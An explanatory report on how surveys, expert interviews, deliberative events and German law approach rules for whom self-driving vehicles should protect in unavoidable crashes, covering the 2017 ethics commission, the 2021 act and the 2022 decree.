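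However, the survey did not ask anyone to buy a car, and a daily commuter would take on the added risk thousands of times. Krügel and Uhl suggest that developers could train driving software on the judgments of a representative sample and treat the result as a kind of consensus. But their main results are average positions, which can hide disagreement. If half the respondents had stayed in the middle and half had moved sixteen steps, the average would be eight steps from the middle, a position nobody chose.

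Cyclists got slightly more room than a car with one occupant, though the difference was not statistically significant with one person on each side. Every crash in the survey was fatal, so cyclists' greater fragility does not easily explain the extra room. Krügel and Uhl think it could be justified because cyclists pose less danger to others.

### What vehicle experts say when challenged

Members of the public might disagree because they know little about the technology. For *All things equal*, Milford, Malgir and colleagues (2025) instead interviewed 46 people who design, deploy or regulate self-driving vehicles, or work in closely related fields. In one of two scenarios, a car rounds a blind bend and must hit one of two pedestrians. In the other, a boulder falls in front of the car. The occupant will die if the car hits it, and the only way around it is over the pavement, where the car would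 kill somebody on foot. The interviewers then challenged each expert's first answer by changing the details, for instance by adding people, changing someone's age or putting a pedestrian on the wrong side of the road.

Thirteen experts kept their answers in both scenarios, eight changed both, and eight changed one. Another eleven wavered without committing to a new position, and six avoided the question.

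Their reasons varied just as much. Seventeen appealed to the number of lives, but often with conditions. One was reluctant to sacrifice a single person unless it would save quite a lot of others, because people who use the car take on a risk that pedestrians do not. Others argued that steering away from a group is safer because its movements are harder to predict than one person's. Ten put the rules of the road first, and some of them would not let a car mount the pavement however many passengers it would save. One worried that letting a car break one rule would soon require an endless list of exceptions. Ten appealed to responsibility. Eight experts held to this in the boulder scenario whatever the interviewers changed, because the occupant had chosen to travel by car and the pedestrian had not. Three would always protect the occupant.

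Five experts said that a person's character or value to society should count. This is surprising, since the public experiments found little support for ranking people by status. The format may be partly responsible, because the interviewers asked what the experts would like to know about the two pedestrians, which leads people to think of differences between them.

Because each interview went differently, Milford and colleagues cannot say which reasons generally outweigh others. Nearly all the experts also worked in Western countries. But the interviews give little support to the idea that technical knowledge would settle which rule to adopt, since a government that left the choice to engineers would get different rules from different engineers.

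### Which disagreements survive

The case for regional rules or personal settings is weakest for sex and social status. Most people in the American and British experiments want cars to ignore both when given that option, so banning cars from considering them would overrule relatively few people. Some of the regional variation in the Moral Machine results may also reflect the forced choice, but these experiments did not test that outside a few Western countries.

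Age is a harder issue because the share of people who want a car to ignore it ranges from 41% to 77%, depending on the wording. A government could therefore get a majority for either policy by choosing how to word the question. The conflict between passengers and pedestrians also remains, but it is much milder under a rule that distributes small risks than under one that selects a victim.

People disagree most persistently about when a car may do something other than save the most people. They support saving more lives in nearly every question format, but many also want the car to stay in its lane, spare those who obey the law, or put the risk on those who chose to travel by car. Veil-of-ignorance exercises leave out these considerations, and experts who considered them directly disagreed.

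## What happens to opinions when citizens deliberate

People in surveys and experiments usually answer alone, within minutes, about machines they have hardly thought about. They might disagree less if they had more time, reliable information and a chance to hear other people's reasons. If so, a government could mandate a single rule for allocating harm with less resistance than the surveys suggest. But if people still disagree after a proper discussion, hasty answers don't explain their disagreement, and the case for regional rules or personal settings is stronger.

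### How a deliberative poll works

A deliberative poll tries to find out what a population would think about an issue if it had the chance to deliberate. James Fishkin, an American political scientist, developed the method in the late 1980s. The organisers survey a random sample, usually of a few hundred people, and invite them to an event that lasts about a weekend. Participants receive briefing material that supporters of rival positions have checked for balance. They discuss it in small groups with trained moderators, without being asked to reach an agreement, and put questions to experts who disagree with one another. At the end they answer the same survey again in private.

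Because the same people answer twice, researchers can see changes of opinion that the totals don't show. Suppose 50 out of 100 people favour harm minimisation before the event and 50 favour it afterwards. Perhaps nobody changed their mind, or perhaps 20 supporters and 20 opponents switched sides. If 40 people switched, opinion on the rule is far from settled, and a legislature should be slower to rely on it.

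A citizens' assembly also picks its members by lottery, but it is often smaller, meets over several weekends and ends with joint recommendations. A workshop, which brings together a dozen or so recruits for a few hours, can reveal what people mean by their answers but is too small to estimate how many people in the country agree. Laboratory researchers can isolate the effect of discussion by comparing people's answers with and without it, but the discussion may last only two or three minutes and participants rarely hear from experts.

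A deliberative poll on collision rules would present a random sample of people with the arguments for rules such as "minimise harm" and "brake and stay in lane", then ask each person which rule the law should require. None of the relevant laboratory experiments or British exercises asked a random sample to choose between such rules.

### What groups accept together

Assemblies produce group decisions, while deliberative polls collect private answers, and the two can differ. Two experiments in *Moral Decisions in (and for) Groups* (Keshmirian, 2021) measured both. *Many heads are more utilitarian than one* (Keshmirian, Deroy and Bahrami, 2022) later reported them.

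In the first experiment, 73 people came to a laboratory in Munich in groups of four or five. Each person read 16 stories alone and rated what the main character did from 1 (not acceptable at all) to 7 (totally acceptable). In every story, the character broke a moral rule to benefit a larger number of people. Half the stories came from earlier research on dilemmas such as killing one person to save several. The others were closer to everyday life, such as one in which a journalist ignores evidence that a foreign government ordered a murder, because publishing it would wreck a trade deal that will create 10,000 jobs. Each group then discussed eight of the stories, for up to three minutes each, and agreed on a joint rating. Afterward, everyone rated all 16 stories again in private.

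The groups found the characters' choices slightly more acceptable than their members had when alone, but the effect did not last. Private ratings after the discussion were no different from those before it, even for the stories the group had discussed. The stories chosen for discussion had an average private rating of 3.99 beforehand and an average joint rating of 4.25. Groups stayed within the range of their members' views, since the most permissive member of each group had given an average rating of 4.76.

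Another 70 people did a similar experiment over Zoom, with eight of the stories. Their average rating was 3.87 alone at first, 4.11 together and 4.01 alone afterwards. The rise was statistically significant but the fall was not, so the online results are weaker evidence that people returned to their original views.

Keshmirian considers several explanations for why groups were more willing than individuals to accept rule-breaking. If people had wanted to look principled in front of others, groups should have been less willing. If the arguments had persuaded people, the change should have lasted, but it didn't. Keshmirian prefers the explanation that breaking a moral rule is stressful to contemplate and that company reduces the stress. Participants in the online experiment did report less anxiety after the group stage than after the first private stage, but they reported even less after the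 final private stage. If feeling calmer made people more accepting, they should have been most accepting in that final stage, and they weren't. Keshmirian acknowledges that this needs further investigation.

A later study, *Moral-dilemma judgments by individuals and groups*, suggests another explanation. It used a statistical model to separate three reasons a group might approve of a harmful act that benefits more people: caring more about consequences, caring less about moral rules, or being less reluctant to act at all. Groups were more sensitive to consequences than individuals but did not differ in the other two respects. If the same holds for cars, a citizens' assembly would give more weight than its members do in private to how many people a manoeuvre saves, without giving less weight to the rule against harming someone on the pavement.

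### When agreement changes minds

People with strongly opposed views can also reach agreement, and here there is better evidence that some of them change their minds. *Reaching Consensus in Polarized Moral Debates* (Navajas, Álvarez Heduan and colleagues, 2019) reports experiments with the audiences of two public events, analysing answers from 3,288 people in Buenos Aires and 582 in Vancouver. Participants rated the acceptability of controversial acts from 0 to 10 and said how confident they were. One story was about an abortion after 20 weeks of pregnancy, and in another, parents hiding from soldiers smother their crying baby to save the rest of the family. Opinion was sharply divided, and 34% to 56% of people chose either 0 or 10, depending on the story.

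Participants then formed groups of three and had up to two minutes per story to agree on a rating. Groups that could not agree wrote an X. In Buenos Aires, participants gave a second private rating afterwards.

Groups agreed less often when their members started further apart. Navajas and colleagues also found that, among groups with the same range of views, those with evenly spread views (such as 0, 5 and 10) were more likely to agree than those in which two members started close together (such as 0, 9 and 10). This counts against the idea that two people with similar views simply outvote the third. Agreement was most likely when the person in the middle was confident and those at the extremes were less so, and the middle person's opinion had the most influence on the joint rating. Moderates tend to be less confident, but 29% of those who chose 5 rated their confidence at 8 or more. The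 researchers call such people "confident grays" and think they act as mediators.

In groups that reached agreement, the private views of the members at the two extremes moved closer together afterwards. One of these members' starting view had a weight of 0.33 in predicting the other's final view. The weight was close to zero in groups that failed to agree and among 98 students who rated the stories twice without talking to anyone. Selection may explain some of this difference, because people who are ready to change their minds are also more likely to reach agreement.

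These results seem to contradict Keshmirian's, but the two studies measured different things. Keshmirian compared average ratings before and after discussion. If one member moves from 2 to 4 and another from 6 to 4, both have changed their minds, but the average is still 4. So Keshmirian's averages do not rule out the movement that Navajas and colleagues found. However, Keshmirian also reports that a group's average view before discussion did not predict its members' later private ratings, which suggests that there was little movement of this kind.

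Discussion does not reliably make people more moderate. In Buenos Aires, the group's average view became more extreme in 41.1% of debates and less extreme in 42.5%, though the shifts towards moderation were larger. A group with lopsided views can reach agreement and become more extreme at the same time. If three people start at 0, 9 and 10, their average is 6.3, but the person in the middle, at 9, has the most influence, so the group can end up agreeing on a view close to 9.

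The design of a deliberative event can affect its result. An assembly on collision rules that happened to include many confident supporters of harm minimisation might reach an agreement that a different randomly chosen group would not. Deliberative polls reduce this problem by using many small groups and collecting answers privately. An assembly could reduce it too by asking members in private, some weeks later, whether they still support their recommendations.

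People may also be too pessimistic about talking to opponents. In *Polarized Moral and Political Discussions* (Niella and Hodges, 2020), pairs tried to agree face to face on how right or wrong something was. Other people, who only imagined having such conversations, expected to reach agreement less often than the pairs did.

### Ethical red lines for a self-driving bus

The Ethical Roads project in Britain tried to turn public views into instructions for a vehicle. In *Self-driving but guided by people*, Reed, Houghton and colleagues (2023) studied what should go into an "ethical goal function", a mathematical description of the values a society wants a machine to follow. Under a proposal in an earlier paper that the project builds on, communities affected by self-driving vehicles would help write the function, and a government agency would oversee the process. The function would be mandatory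 but could differ between places and change over time. Manufacturers or users could still choose a sportier or more comfortable driving style, provided the vehicle stayed within the function's limits.

In a made-up example, a bus gets 0.01 penalty points for each second of delay, 1 for crossing a solid white line and 1,000 for seriously injuring someone. It chooses the manoeuvre with the lowest expected penalty. If it is stuck behind a cyclist for 20 seconds, waiting adds 0.2 points and overtaking across the line adds at least 1, so it waits. If a pedestrian steps out and the bus has a 10% chance of seriously injuring them by staying in lane, the expected penalty for staying is 100 points. Crossing the line with a 0.1% chance of seriously injuring someone has an expected penalty of only 2 points, so the bus crosses.

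The project's survey respondents wanted roughly this behaviour. They rated 30 statements about a self-driving city bus from 0 (completely disagree) to 10 (completely agree). More than 2,000 people took part, most of them recruited through Facebook, and the analysis covers the 1,502 who gave good-quality answers.

| Statement | Average agreement |
|---|---|
| The bus should not break traffic rules to avoid holding up traffic | 7.68 |
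| The bus should break traffic rules if this avoids a collision | 7.32 |
| The bus should take emergency action to avoid a pedestrian who steps out, even if this risks injuring passengers | 6.96 |
| If a collision with another vehicle is unavoidable, the bus should put its passengers first, even at other road users' expense | 5.23 |
| The bus may take more risks to make up lost time | 3.39 |

Respondents leaned towards protecting the pedestrian but were almost evenly divided when the other party was in a vehicle. A goal function would need different weights for the two cases unless there is a reason to treat them alike. An average near 5 is also a poor basis for a weight, because a quarter of respondents chose the midpoint on putting passengers first, while about one in seven chose each end of the scale.

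The project also held two workshops in London, each about three hours long, with 15 participants in total. The participants strongly favoured a bus that always obeys the rules of the road, whereas the survey respondents wanted it to break a rule to prevent an injury. Representing the participants' view in the made-up function would require an infinite penalty for rule-breaking, and the bus would hit the pedestrian rather than cross the line.

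With only 15 participants, the difference could easily reflect who turned up, so it doesn't show that deliberation made people stricter. Reed and colleagues suggest that people may have understood the situations and the technology differently, and propose showing participants simulations of what the vehicle does. The wording probably matters too. "Always obey the rules" sounds right to people until someone mentions a pedestrian. Similarly, most people want a car to ignore age until they learn that a child may die as a result.

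From the survey and workshops together, the researchers drew up five "ethical red lines", meaning principles with broad support that could serve as a starting point for the goal function:

- Self-driving vehicles should make the roads safer.
- The law should set clear rules for how they operate.
- Saving time or money should never justify extra danger.
- Every road user should get the same protection.
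- Operators may share data with bodies such as insurers and the police, if they do so openly and respect privacy law.

Only equal protection bears directly on who should be harmed in an unavoidable crash, and it is too vague to decide the question. If one passenger and three pedestrians are at risk, it could mean counting each life equally and saving the three, or giving each side the same chance of being saved. Some people would protect those outside the vehicle more than passengers, since a passenger has chosen to use the technology and a pedestrian may not have.

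The ranking of values also depends partly on the researchers' judgment. They decided beforehand which statements counted for or against each of eight values. For example, agreeing to an emergency manoeuvre raised the score for other people's safety and lowered the score for passengers' safety. Safety, legality and trust ranked highest and cost ranked lowest, but a different set of statements could have changed the order.

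### What "careful and competent" means to the public

British law requires self-driving vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. The government commissioned workshops on what the public thinks of this standard while it was drafting the safety principles that will apply it. The Department for Transport's *Statement of safety principles public perceptions research* (2026) reports on six workshops with 84 people. Drivers and non-drivers attended separate workshops in or near each of three places: the large city of Leicester, the small city of Stirling, and Acle in rural Norfolk. Participants watched a video, questioned an expert, sorted traffic scenarios and discussed what evidence of safety they would trust. They answered a survey several days before and after the workshops.

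This was closer to a deliberative poll than the Ethical Roads workshops were, but the participants were not a representative sample, and they discussed a general driving standard rather than a collision rule. Support for the standard nearly doubled.

| Is "careful and competent" a reasonable standard for judging self-driving vehicles? | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 37.9% | 72.6% |
| Not sure | 44.8% | 16.7% |
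| No | 17.2% | 10.7% |

The fall in "not sure" answers matches about four fifths of the gain in support. The workshops seem mainly to have helped undecided people form a view, with much less evidence that they won over opponents. This is encouraging for a government with an unfamiliar proposal, but less so for one facing settled disagreement over whether a car may swerve into a bystander.

Opinions changed partly because participants learned what "careful and competent" meant. Many first took it to describe an average driver, which most of them thought too low a standard for a machine. Support grew after the organisers showed a graph that placed careful and competent drivers well above the average. That support depended largely on this interpretation, so it might weaken if regulators or courts applied a lower standard.

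Participants still found the phrase vague. One driver in Stirling counted "15 different opinions about what it means", and another participant there left convinced that it was too subjective to be reliable. Some thought half of all drivers met the standard, while others wanted machines to match the best 5%. Participants suggested adding "considerate" or replacing "careful" with "safe". They described good driving in terms of behaviour, such as anticipating hazards and leaving space, and seldom in terms of casualty figures. They also wanted common sense and intuition, which are hard to write into a technical test.

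More information did not always bring people's opinions closer together. Drivers mostly thought other drivers were already careful and competent, while none of the non-drivers in Leicester thought most drivers were. When participants saw the national figures for deaths and serious injuries, those who trusted drivers tended to think the numbers were low for the amount of driving people do, and those who didn't thought they were high. But a few non-drivers from the Acle area changed their answer after seeing the figures.

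Participants agreed much more about who should set the standard. They wanted the government to define it and independent bodies to check it, and nobody thought that manufacturers should set their own. When asked what evidence they would trust most, 35 of the 84 chose independent certification or audits, and 16 chose real-world data on crashes and injuries. Participants also named the Department for Transport among the bodies they trusted, perhaps partly because it had commissioned the event. These answers support a public mandate over leaving the matter to industry. They are weaker evidence about personal settings, because people who distrust carmakers may still trust car owners.

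People in the city talked more about pedestrians and reading other road users' body language. People in the countryside were more concerned with speed, blind bends, single-track lanes, animals, farm machinery and what a vehicle does when it loses its internet connection. They also wanted trials on local roads. These differences are a good reason to test vehicles where they will operate, but they give little reason to let regions adopt different rules about whom to protect. A vehicle that can handle both a tractor on a narrow lane and a crowded crossing could follow the same rule in both places.

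Two findings do bear on crashes. Non-drivers from the Acle area wanted vehicles to follow the Highway Code very closely, but also to "stick to the laws, unless avoiding an accident". This exception is close to what the Ethical Roads survey found, and it suggests that even people who want strict obedience may allow exceptions once they think about a collision. Participants who considered descriptions of road incidents also rarely accepted any excuse, and said that a careful and competent driver would have avoided the crash. A manufacturer that explains after a death that every manoeuvre would have harmed someone may meet the same response, whichever rule the car followed.

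### Whether a vote makes the losing side accept a rule

Even a good discussion will leave some people on the losing side. They might still accept the result if they think the procedure was fair, and a government could then mandate a disputed rule without persuading everyone that it is right. Caro-Burnett and Kaneko (2021), in *Is Society Ready for A.I. Ethical Decision Making?*, tested part of this idea in an experiment at Hiroshima University with respondents from several countries, including Japan, the United States, Bolivia and India.

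Respondents gave one to five stars to a self-driving car's decision in each of 15 crashes, where it had hit one set of people and spared another. One group first voted in a fictional referendum on whether to let artificial intelligence make ethical decisions, and the proposal always won. A second group first learned that a fictional government had simply decided to allow it, and stated their position. A control group only rated the car's decisions.

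Among people who initially opposed the idea, those who could vote viewed the cars' decisions more favourably, even though they lost, while those who had the policy imposed on them viewed the decisions less favourably. This suggests that giving people a vote can reduce their opposition and that imposing a policy can increase it.

Trust in government seemed to matter as well. Telling people about the new policy improved their view of the cars' decisions on average in Japan and the United States, but worsened it in Bolivia and India. Caro-Burnett and Kaneko connect this with the quality of political institutions, but that explanation is tentative because the four countries differ in many other ways.

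The comparison between opponents has a weakness too. Some voted against a proposal and others objected to a decision already taken, so the two groups may have contained different kinds of people. Some answers may also be unreliable. The researchers included three crashes in which the car hit three people to spare one or two of the same age group, and expected everyone to disapprove, but only about 65% of participants did so consistently. In early trials, some people who had given the unexpected answer said they had not understood the task or had answered untruthfully because they feared someone was monitoring them.

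The policy in the experiment was also more general than a collision rule. Someone can lose a vote on whether machines may make ethical decisions without giving up anything. Losing a vote on harm minimisation is harder to accept, because the person may later have to ride in a car that would sacrifice them.

Another of the researchers' experiments suggests one way discussion could help. Respondents judged self-driving cars no more harshly than human drivers when rating specific crashes, but they were more negative when asked directly whether machines should be allowed to make such decisions. Caro-Burnett and Kaneko found that people answering the direct question were partly reporting what they thought society believed. If that is also true of collision rules, some of the apparent opposition comes from people guessing that others are opposed, and they can check those guesses by meeting and talking.

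A deliberative poll could measure acceptance separately from preference by asking participants, in the final private questionnaire, which rule they like best and which others they could live with. Suppose 45% prefer harm minimisation and 60% would accept it as law, 30% prefer sparing people outside the car and 65% would accept that, and 25% prefer staying in lane and 85% would accept that. A government that counted only first choices would mandate harm minimisation, and 40% of citizens would object. If it mandated staying in lane instead, 15% would object, but more people might die.

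## Germany: the 2017 ethics rules and the laws that followed

The German government consulted experts rather than a random sample of citizens. The transport minister, Alexander Dobrindt, appointed the Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017), which first met on 30 September 2016 and published 20 ethical rules less than nine months later. Parliament wrote some of them into law in 2021, and the transport ministry added to them by decree in 2022.

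### The commission

Udo Di Fabio, a law professor and former judge of the Federal Constitutional Court, chaired the 14-member commission. The other members included lawyers, philosophers, software experts and a Catholic bishop. Ulrich Eichhorn ran research and development at Volkswagen, and Renata Jungo Brüngger sat on the board of Daimler, whose Mercedes brand was criticised that same autumn for promising to put the owners of its cars first. The commission also included the heads of the ADAC automobile club and the federation of consumer organisations. Nobody came from an organisation for pedestrians or cyclists, although the rules help determine how far a car may endanger them to protect its occupants.

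A working group under Eric Hilgendorf, a professor of criminal law, dealt with unavoidable harm. The full commission met five times at the ministry and tried out manufacturers' experimental vehicles. At a separate meeting in January 2017 it questioned outside experts, including the philosopher Julian Nida-Rümelin on dilemmas and a director of the car industry's association. The commission's account of this work includes no survey or citizens' meeting. Rule 12 entitles the public to information about the technology, but not to a say in the rules. Bonnefon's complaint that citizens had no chance to state their preferences therefore seems fair. But the commission had several lawyers and was well placed to consider constitutional limits, which mattered most in its discussion of crashes.

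### The rules on harm

Rule 2 allows the state to license automated vehicles only if they are expected to cause less harm than human drivers, which the commission calls a positive balance of risks. Suppose self-driving vehicles would cut a country's road deaths from 3,000 a year to 2,000, but 200 of those 2,000 people would have survived if humans had been driving. The balance is positive, so the state may license the vehicles. The commission accepts the deaths of some people who would otherwise have lived, as long as nobody can identify them in advance and total deaths fall. It finds the same tradeoff much harder to accept within a single crash.

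Under rule 5, designers must try to prevent dilemmas. They can use better sensors and brakes, signals that warn people at risk, "intelligent" roads, or limits on where a vehicle may operate. Vehicles should also drive defensively and pose as little risk as possible to vulnerable road users. This makes rule 5 more relevant to ordinary driving than the rules about crashes are.

Rule 7 requires a vehicle to damage property or harm animals if this prevents injury to people. Even this ranking gave the commission some trouble, because property damage such as an oil spill from a road tanker or a power cut across a metropolitan region might injure people later. Engineers cannot yet build a car that predicts such consequences, so the commission kept the simple version, which is technically feasible and should prevent the most harm in most cases.

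Rule 8 covers genuine dilemmas, such as a choice between one life and another. The commission thinks these depend too much on the particular situation to be standardised or to have an ethically unquestionable answer that could be programmed. It relies on the distinction in German criminal law between an unlawful act and a culpable one. In a case the lawyer Hans Welzel described in 1951, a runaway goods wagon is about to hit a passenger train, and a railway official diverts it onto a siding, where it kills three workers. Welzel thought the official was not culpable. Similarly, a driver who kills one person in an emergency to save others acts unlawfully, but a court may look back at the circumstances and decide not to blame the driver. A programmer faces no emergency, so this leniency is hard to turn into a rule for software. The commission suggests that an independent public agency study crashes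 and draw lessons from them.

Rule 9 nevertheless sets some general limits for unavoidable crashes:

- A vehicle may not distinguish between people by personal characteristics such as age, sex, or physical or mental condition.
- It may not offset victims against one another, meaning that it may not weigh some people's lives against others', as in sacrificing one person to save several.
- General programming to reduce the number of injuries "may be justifiable".
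- People who take part in creating the risks of traffic must not sacrifice people who don't.

It is hard to see how programming can reduce the number of injuries without ever offsetting victims against one another. The commission tries to explain how in section 1.6 of its report.

### Reducing risk without offsetting lives

Section 1.6 relies on a judgment about hijacked aircraft. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Germany passed an Aviation Security Act that let the armed forces shoot down a passenger plane if hijackers were about to use it as a weapon. The Federal Constitutional Court struck down this power on 15 February 2006. Article 1(1) of the Basic Law, Germany's constitution, makes human dignity inviolable, and the court held that a state that kills innocent passengers to save other people treats the passengers as mere instruments. It did not accept that the passengers had less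 protection because they would probably have died soon anyway. The commission acknowledges that lawyers and philosophers dispute the judgment, but thinks legislators should respect it.

The commission then argues that programming a car is different, because engineers do it before anyone knows who will be hurt. A program that minimised deaths and injuries could be compatible with human dignity if it reduced the risk to every road user equally. Even the people it killed would have had reason to want it beforehand. The report compares this to compulsory vaccination, which harms a few people whom nobody can identify in advance but lowers the risk for everyone.

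This condition is hard to meet. In the earlier example of a million people, harm minimisation meets it if everyone is equally exposed, but not if half of them mostly drive and half mostly walk, because it then raises the drivers' risk. Real populations are much more like the second case. The condition would be easier to meet if the comparison were with today's human drivers, since self-driving vehicles might make everyone safer, though still not by the same amount. The commission does not specify which comparison it means.

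The commission refuses to conclude that a car may sacrifice one person to save several. It regards killing or seriously injuring someone with an autonomous vehicle as always wrong, and holds that nobody has a duty to die for others, even when that is the only way to save them.

The commission then suggests a possible exception. If several people are already in imminent danger and the only aim is to save as many of them as possible, it seems reasonable to require the manoeuvre that would kill the fewest. The commission says its members reached no consensus on this point, and it recommends further research.

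The boundary of this exception is unclear. In 1915 another German lawyer, Josef Kohler, imagined a car that cannot stop in time and will kill someone whether it goes straight, left or right. If the people on all three paths are already in danger, the car may take the path with the fewest people. If only those straight ahead are in danger, turning towards anyone else is offsetting. The answer therefore depends on where the car was already heading, but a vehicle that keeps comparing possible paths may not have a definite heading. The exception is also hard to reconcile with the 2006 judgment, since the passengers on a hijacked plane are in imminent danger too, and shooting it down might save the most people.

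The commission argues that manufacturers are not always liable, even if every killing by a vehicle is wrong. It compares collision-avoidance systems to airbags. A death caused by an airbag that inflates improperly is still a wrong, but the manufacturer is not liable if it did everything people could reasonably expect of it to minimise the risk.

### Whether a car is like a hijacked plane

There are good reasons to doubt that the judgment applies to cars. Shooting down a plane kills particular people almost for certain, on the orders of the state, whereas a car's options usually carry different chances of hurting someone. Suppose staying in lane has a 90% chance of killing each of three pedestrians, while swerving has a 10% chance of killing someone on the pavement. Swerving cuts the expected deaths from 2.7 to 0.1, and the person on the pavement will probably survive. That looks more like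 reducing risk than sacrificing somebody. If the chance of killing the person on the pavement were also 90%, swerving would still cut the expected deaths to 0.9, but the comparison with the plane would be much stronger. The commission gives no threshold at which reducing risk becomes sacrificing someone.

The European Court of Human Rights has also treated risk differently from certain death. In 2002 Russian forces used gas to end a hostage-taking at a Moscow theatre, and many hostages died. The court accepted the use of the gas itself, partly because the hostages had a real chance of surviving it. However, the rescuers were also trying to save the hostages they put at risk, whereas swerving doesn't help the person the car hits.

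Another difference is that road users can be thought of as a community that shares a danger. Most people both ride and walk, and before a crash none of them knows which group they will be in. Passengers on a hijacked plane and spectators in the stadium below have no such relationship. Like the veil of ignorance, this argument is weaker when people are not equally exposed to the danger.

A defender of the analogy can reply that the person on the pavement is as much an individual as a passenger on the plane. Lawmakers who require cars to turn towards the smaller group have decided in advance that this person may die to save others, even if nobody yet knows who that person will be. Most German legal scholars agree, and interpret Article 1(1) as a strict ban on offsetting lives.

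### What became law

Dobrindt and Di Fabio presented the report on 20 June 2017, according to acatech's *BMVI Ethics Commission publishes automated driving guidelines* (2017). Germany's first law on automated driving took effect the next day. It came too early to include the rules and was still written for cars with a driver ready to take over.

In August the federal government responded with an action plan (Bundesregierung, 2017). It promised binding rules requiring vehicles to avoid dilemma situations as far as possible, always put preventing injury before preventing property damage, and never classify people by personal characteristics. The plan's summary of the report included the ban on offsetting, but its list of promised rules did not. Instead, the government said it would continue to study dilemma situations. The ban had therefore dropped out of the plans for legislation within about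 two months, long before anyone drafted the act.

The 2021 act allows vehicles to operate without a driver in approved areas. Section 1e requires them to have an accident-avoidance system designed to avoid and reduce harm. If the system cannot avoid harming one legally protected interest or another, it must account for the importance of each and give human life the highest priority. If it cannot avoid endangering human life, it must not weigh people by personal characteristics.

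The government gave its reasons in the bill it sent to parliament in March 2021, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und des Pflichtversicherungsgesetzes* (Bundesregierung, 2021). It argued that any rule on dilemma situations has to respect human dignity and the right to life, and that a general rule is more suitable because legislators cannot regulate every individual dilemma without leaving gaps. This is a good reason not to list individual dilemmas in the law, but it doesn't explain why the ban on offsetting victims is missing, since that ban is as general as the one on weighing people by age. The commission's failure to agree is a more likely explanation, although the bill does not mention it.

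The 2022 decree fills in technical details. The version sent to the Bundesrat, the chamber that represents the German states, is the Bundesministerium für Digitales und Verkehr's *Verordnung zur Regelung des Betriebs von Kraftfahrzeugen mit automatisierter und autonomer Fahrfunktion* (2022). If a vehicle can avoid a collision that threatens its occupants' lives only by endangering the lives of people outside, it must not give protecting those people a lower priority than protecting its occupants. Lawyers call this the "Mercedes rule", after remarks that Christoph von Hugo made and retracted in 2016.

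| The commission's rule | What the act or decree requires |
|---|---|
| A positive balance of risks (rule 2) | Tests must be able to show that the vehicle is safer than human-driven ones |
| Prevent dilemma situations (rule 5) | The vehicle must avoid and reduce harm |
| People before animals and property (rule 7) | Human life has the highest priority |
| No distinction by personal characteristics (rule 9) | The same |
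| No offsetting of victims (rule 9) | Nothing |
| No sacrifice of the uninvolved (rule 9) | The vehicle may not rank people outside below its occupants |

The decree also requires a vehicle to handle danger by recognising the people, animals and objects around it, predicting how they will move, weighing the risks to everything the law protects, and carrying out a suitable manoeuvre. Some of the rules are precise. For example, vehicles must assume that other moving vehicles can brake at no more than 10 metres per second squared. But the decree gives no comparable figure for how much risk to one person is acceptable in order to reduce the risk to another.

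Germany has chosen a single set of limits for the whole country. State authorities approve the areas where a vehicle may operate, but they cannot set their own rules about whom it protects. The federal government justified national rules by noting that traffic crosses state borders.

Personal ethical settings hardly come up in the German rules, because both the bill and the decree assume that private citizens will not own these vehicles in the foreseeable future. The expected owners are companies and public bodies that run shuttles, deliveries and similar services. A setting that always put occupants first would break the Mercedes rule, though one that put them last might be legal. An operator would also need permission from the Federal Motor Transport Authority to install an ethical knob, as for any later change to an approved vehicle.

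### A child or an adult

If a car must hit either a child or an adult, both the 2017 rules and the act forbid it from choosing to hit the adult because of age, but neither requires it to hit the child. The car needs some other way to decide, such as staying in its lane. That was the most popular impartial option in the experiment by Paulo and colleagues.

The ban also limits harm minimisation. A car that minimised expected deaths would tend to steer towards the young, but in Germany it may not use age this way, even if it could estimate age reliably. Helmets are a harder case because a helmet is equipment and arguably not a personal characteristic. A manufacturer might therefore be allowed to program a car to hit the motorcyclist who is wearing one.

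German traffic law distinguishes by age before a crash. Drivers must slow down and be ready to brake near children and older people, and the act requires self-driving vehicles to obey the same traffic rules as drivers. A car must therefore take extra care around children, but may not favour a child when it cannot avoid hitting someone. The two rules are consistent if the purpose of the ban is to stop machines from ranking lives, since taking extra care near a school does not mean sacrificing someone else.

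Many people will still find the result hard to accept, and rule 9's ban on distinguishing between people by age conflicts with the strong preference for sparing the young among Moral Machine participants. It is less certain that the ban defies public opinion. In later experiments, most people chose equal treatment of young and old as a general option, but only a minority chose it as a concrete rule such as staying in lane. A government could probably defend the ban easily in a general debate, but would find it much harder to defend after a car had hit a child and spared an adult.

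### One person or three

Suppose three people are in the car's lane and one is on the pavement. Under the 2017 rules' ban on offsetting victims, the car must not swerve, because the person on the pavement would otherwise be in no danger. The act contains no such ban, and its instruction to reduce harm could be a reason to swerve.

The decree requires a vehicle to avoid collisions if it can do so by emergency braking or by an evasive manoeuvre that doesn't endanger anyone else. This duty doesn't cover a swerve that threatens the person on the pavement, so a car that brakes and hits the three people seems to comply. It is less clear whether a car that swerves also complies, because it would have to break the traffic rule against driving on the pavement, and many constitutional lawyers would object that it had offset lives against one another. A cautious manufacturer would therefore have good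 reason to choose braking, although the law doesn't require it.

Now suppose that all four people are in the road and the car must hit either one of them or the other three. In this case, some of the commission's members would have let the car save the three. The act and the decree do not address the case, but nothing in their wording counts against hitting the one person, because that choice reduces harm, does not depend on personal characteristics and does not favour the occupants.

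### An occupant or a pedestrian

In the boulder scenario that Milford and colleagues put to experts, the car can save its occupant only by swerving onto the pavement and killing a pedestrian. The Mercedes rule fits this case exactly, but it is weaker than rule 9. A car that chose at random would not rank anybody lower, but it would kill the pedestrian half the time. Under rule 9, the car could never swerve, because the pedestrian has no part in the risk that the car creates.

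The tunnel case is more difficult because the commission never defines who is "involved" in creating the risks of traffic. A child on foot adds very little risk, but she did run into the road. In section 1.7 of the report, the commission holds that occupants have no duty to sacrifice their lives and that protecting oneself does not automatically come second. It also repeats that people who create traffic risks must not sacrifice others. The most plausible way to combine these views is that a car may brake in its lane even if it hits somebody who has entered its path, but may not turn towards somebody who has not.

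The decree leads to a similar result for a different reason, allowing the car to brake and hit the child. The decree's duty to take evasive action does not cover manoeuvres that endanger the occupants, so this provision does not require the car to hit the wall. The Mercedes rule, as worded, does not apply either, because hitting the child would not threaten the occupant.

The same reasoning seems to hold if there are three children, although minimising harm would then kill only a third as many people. A manufacturer could try to justify a different program by pointing to the decree's general requirement to weigh risks, but it would have to explain why its car had killed a customer when the law did not clearly require this.

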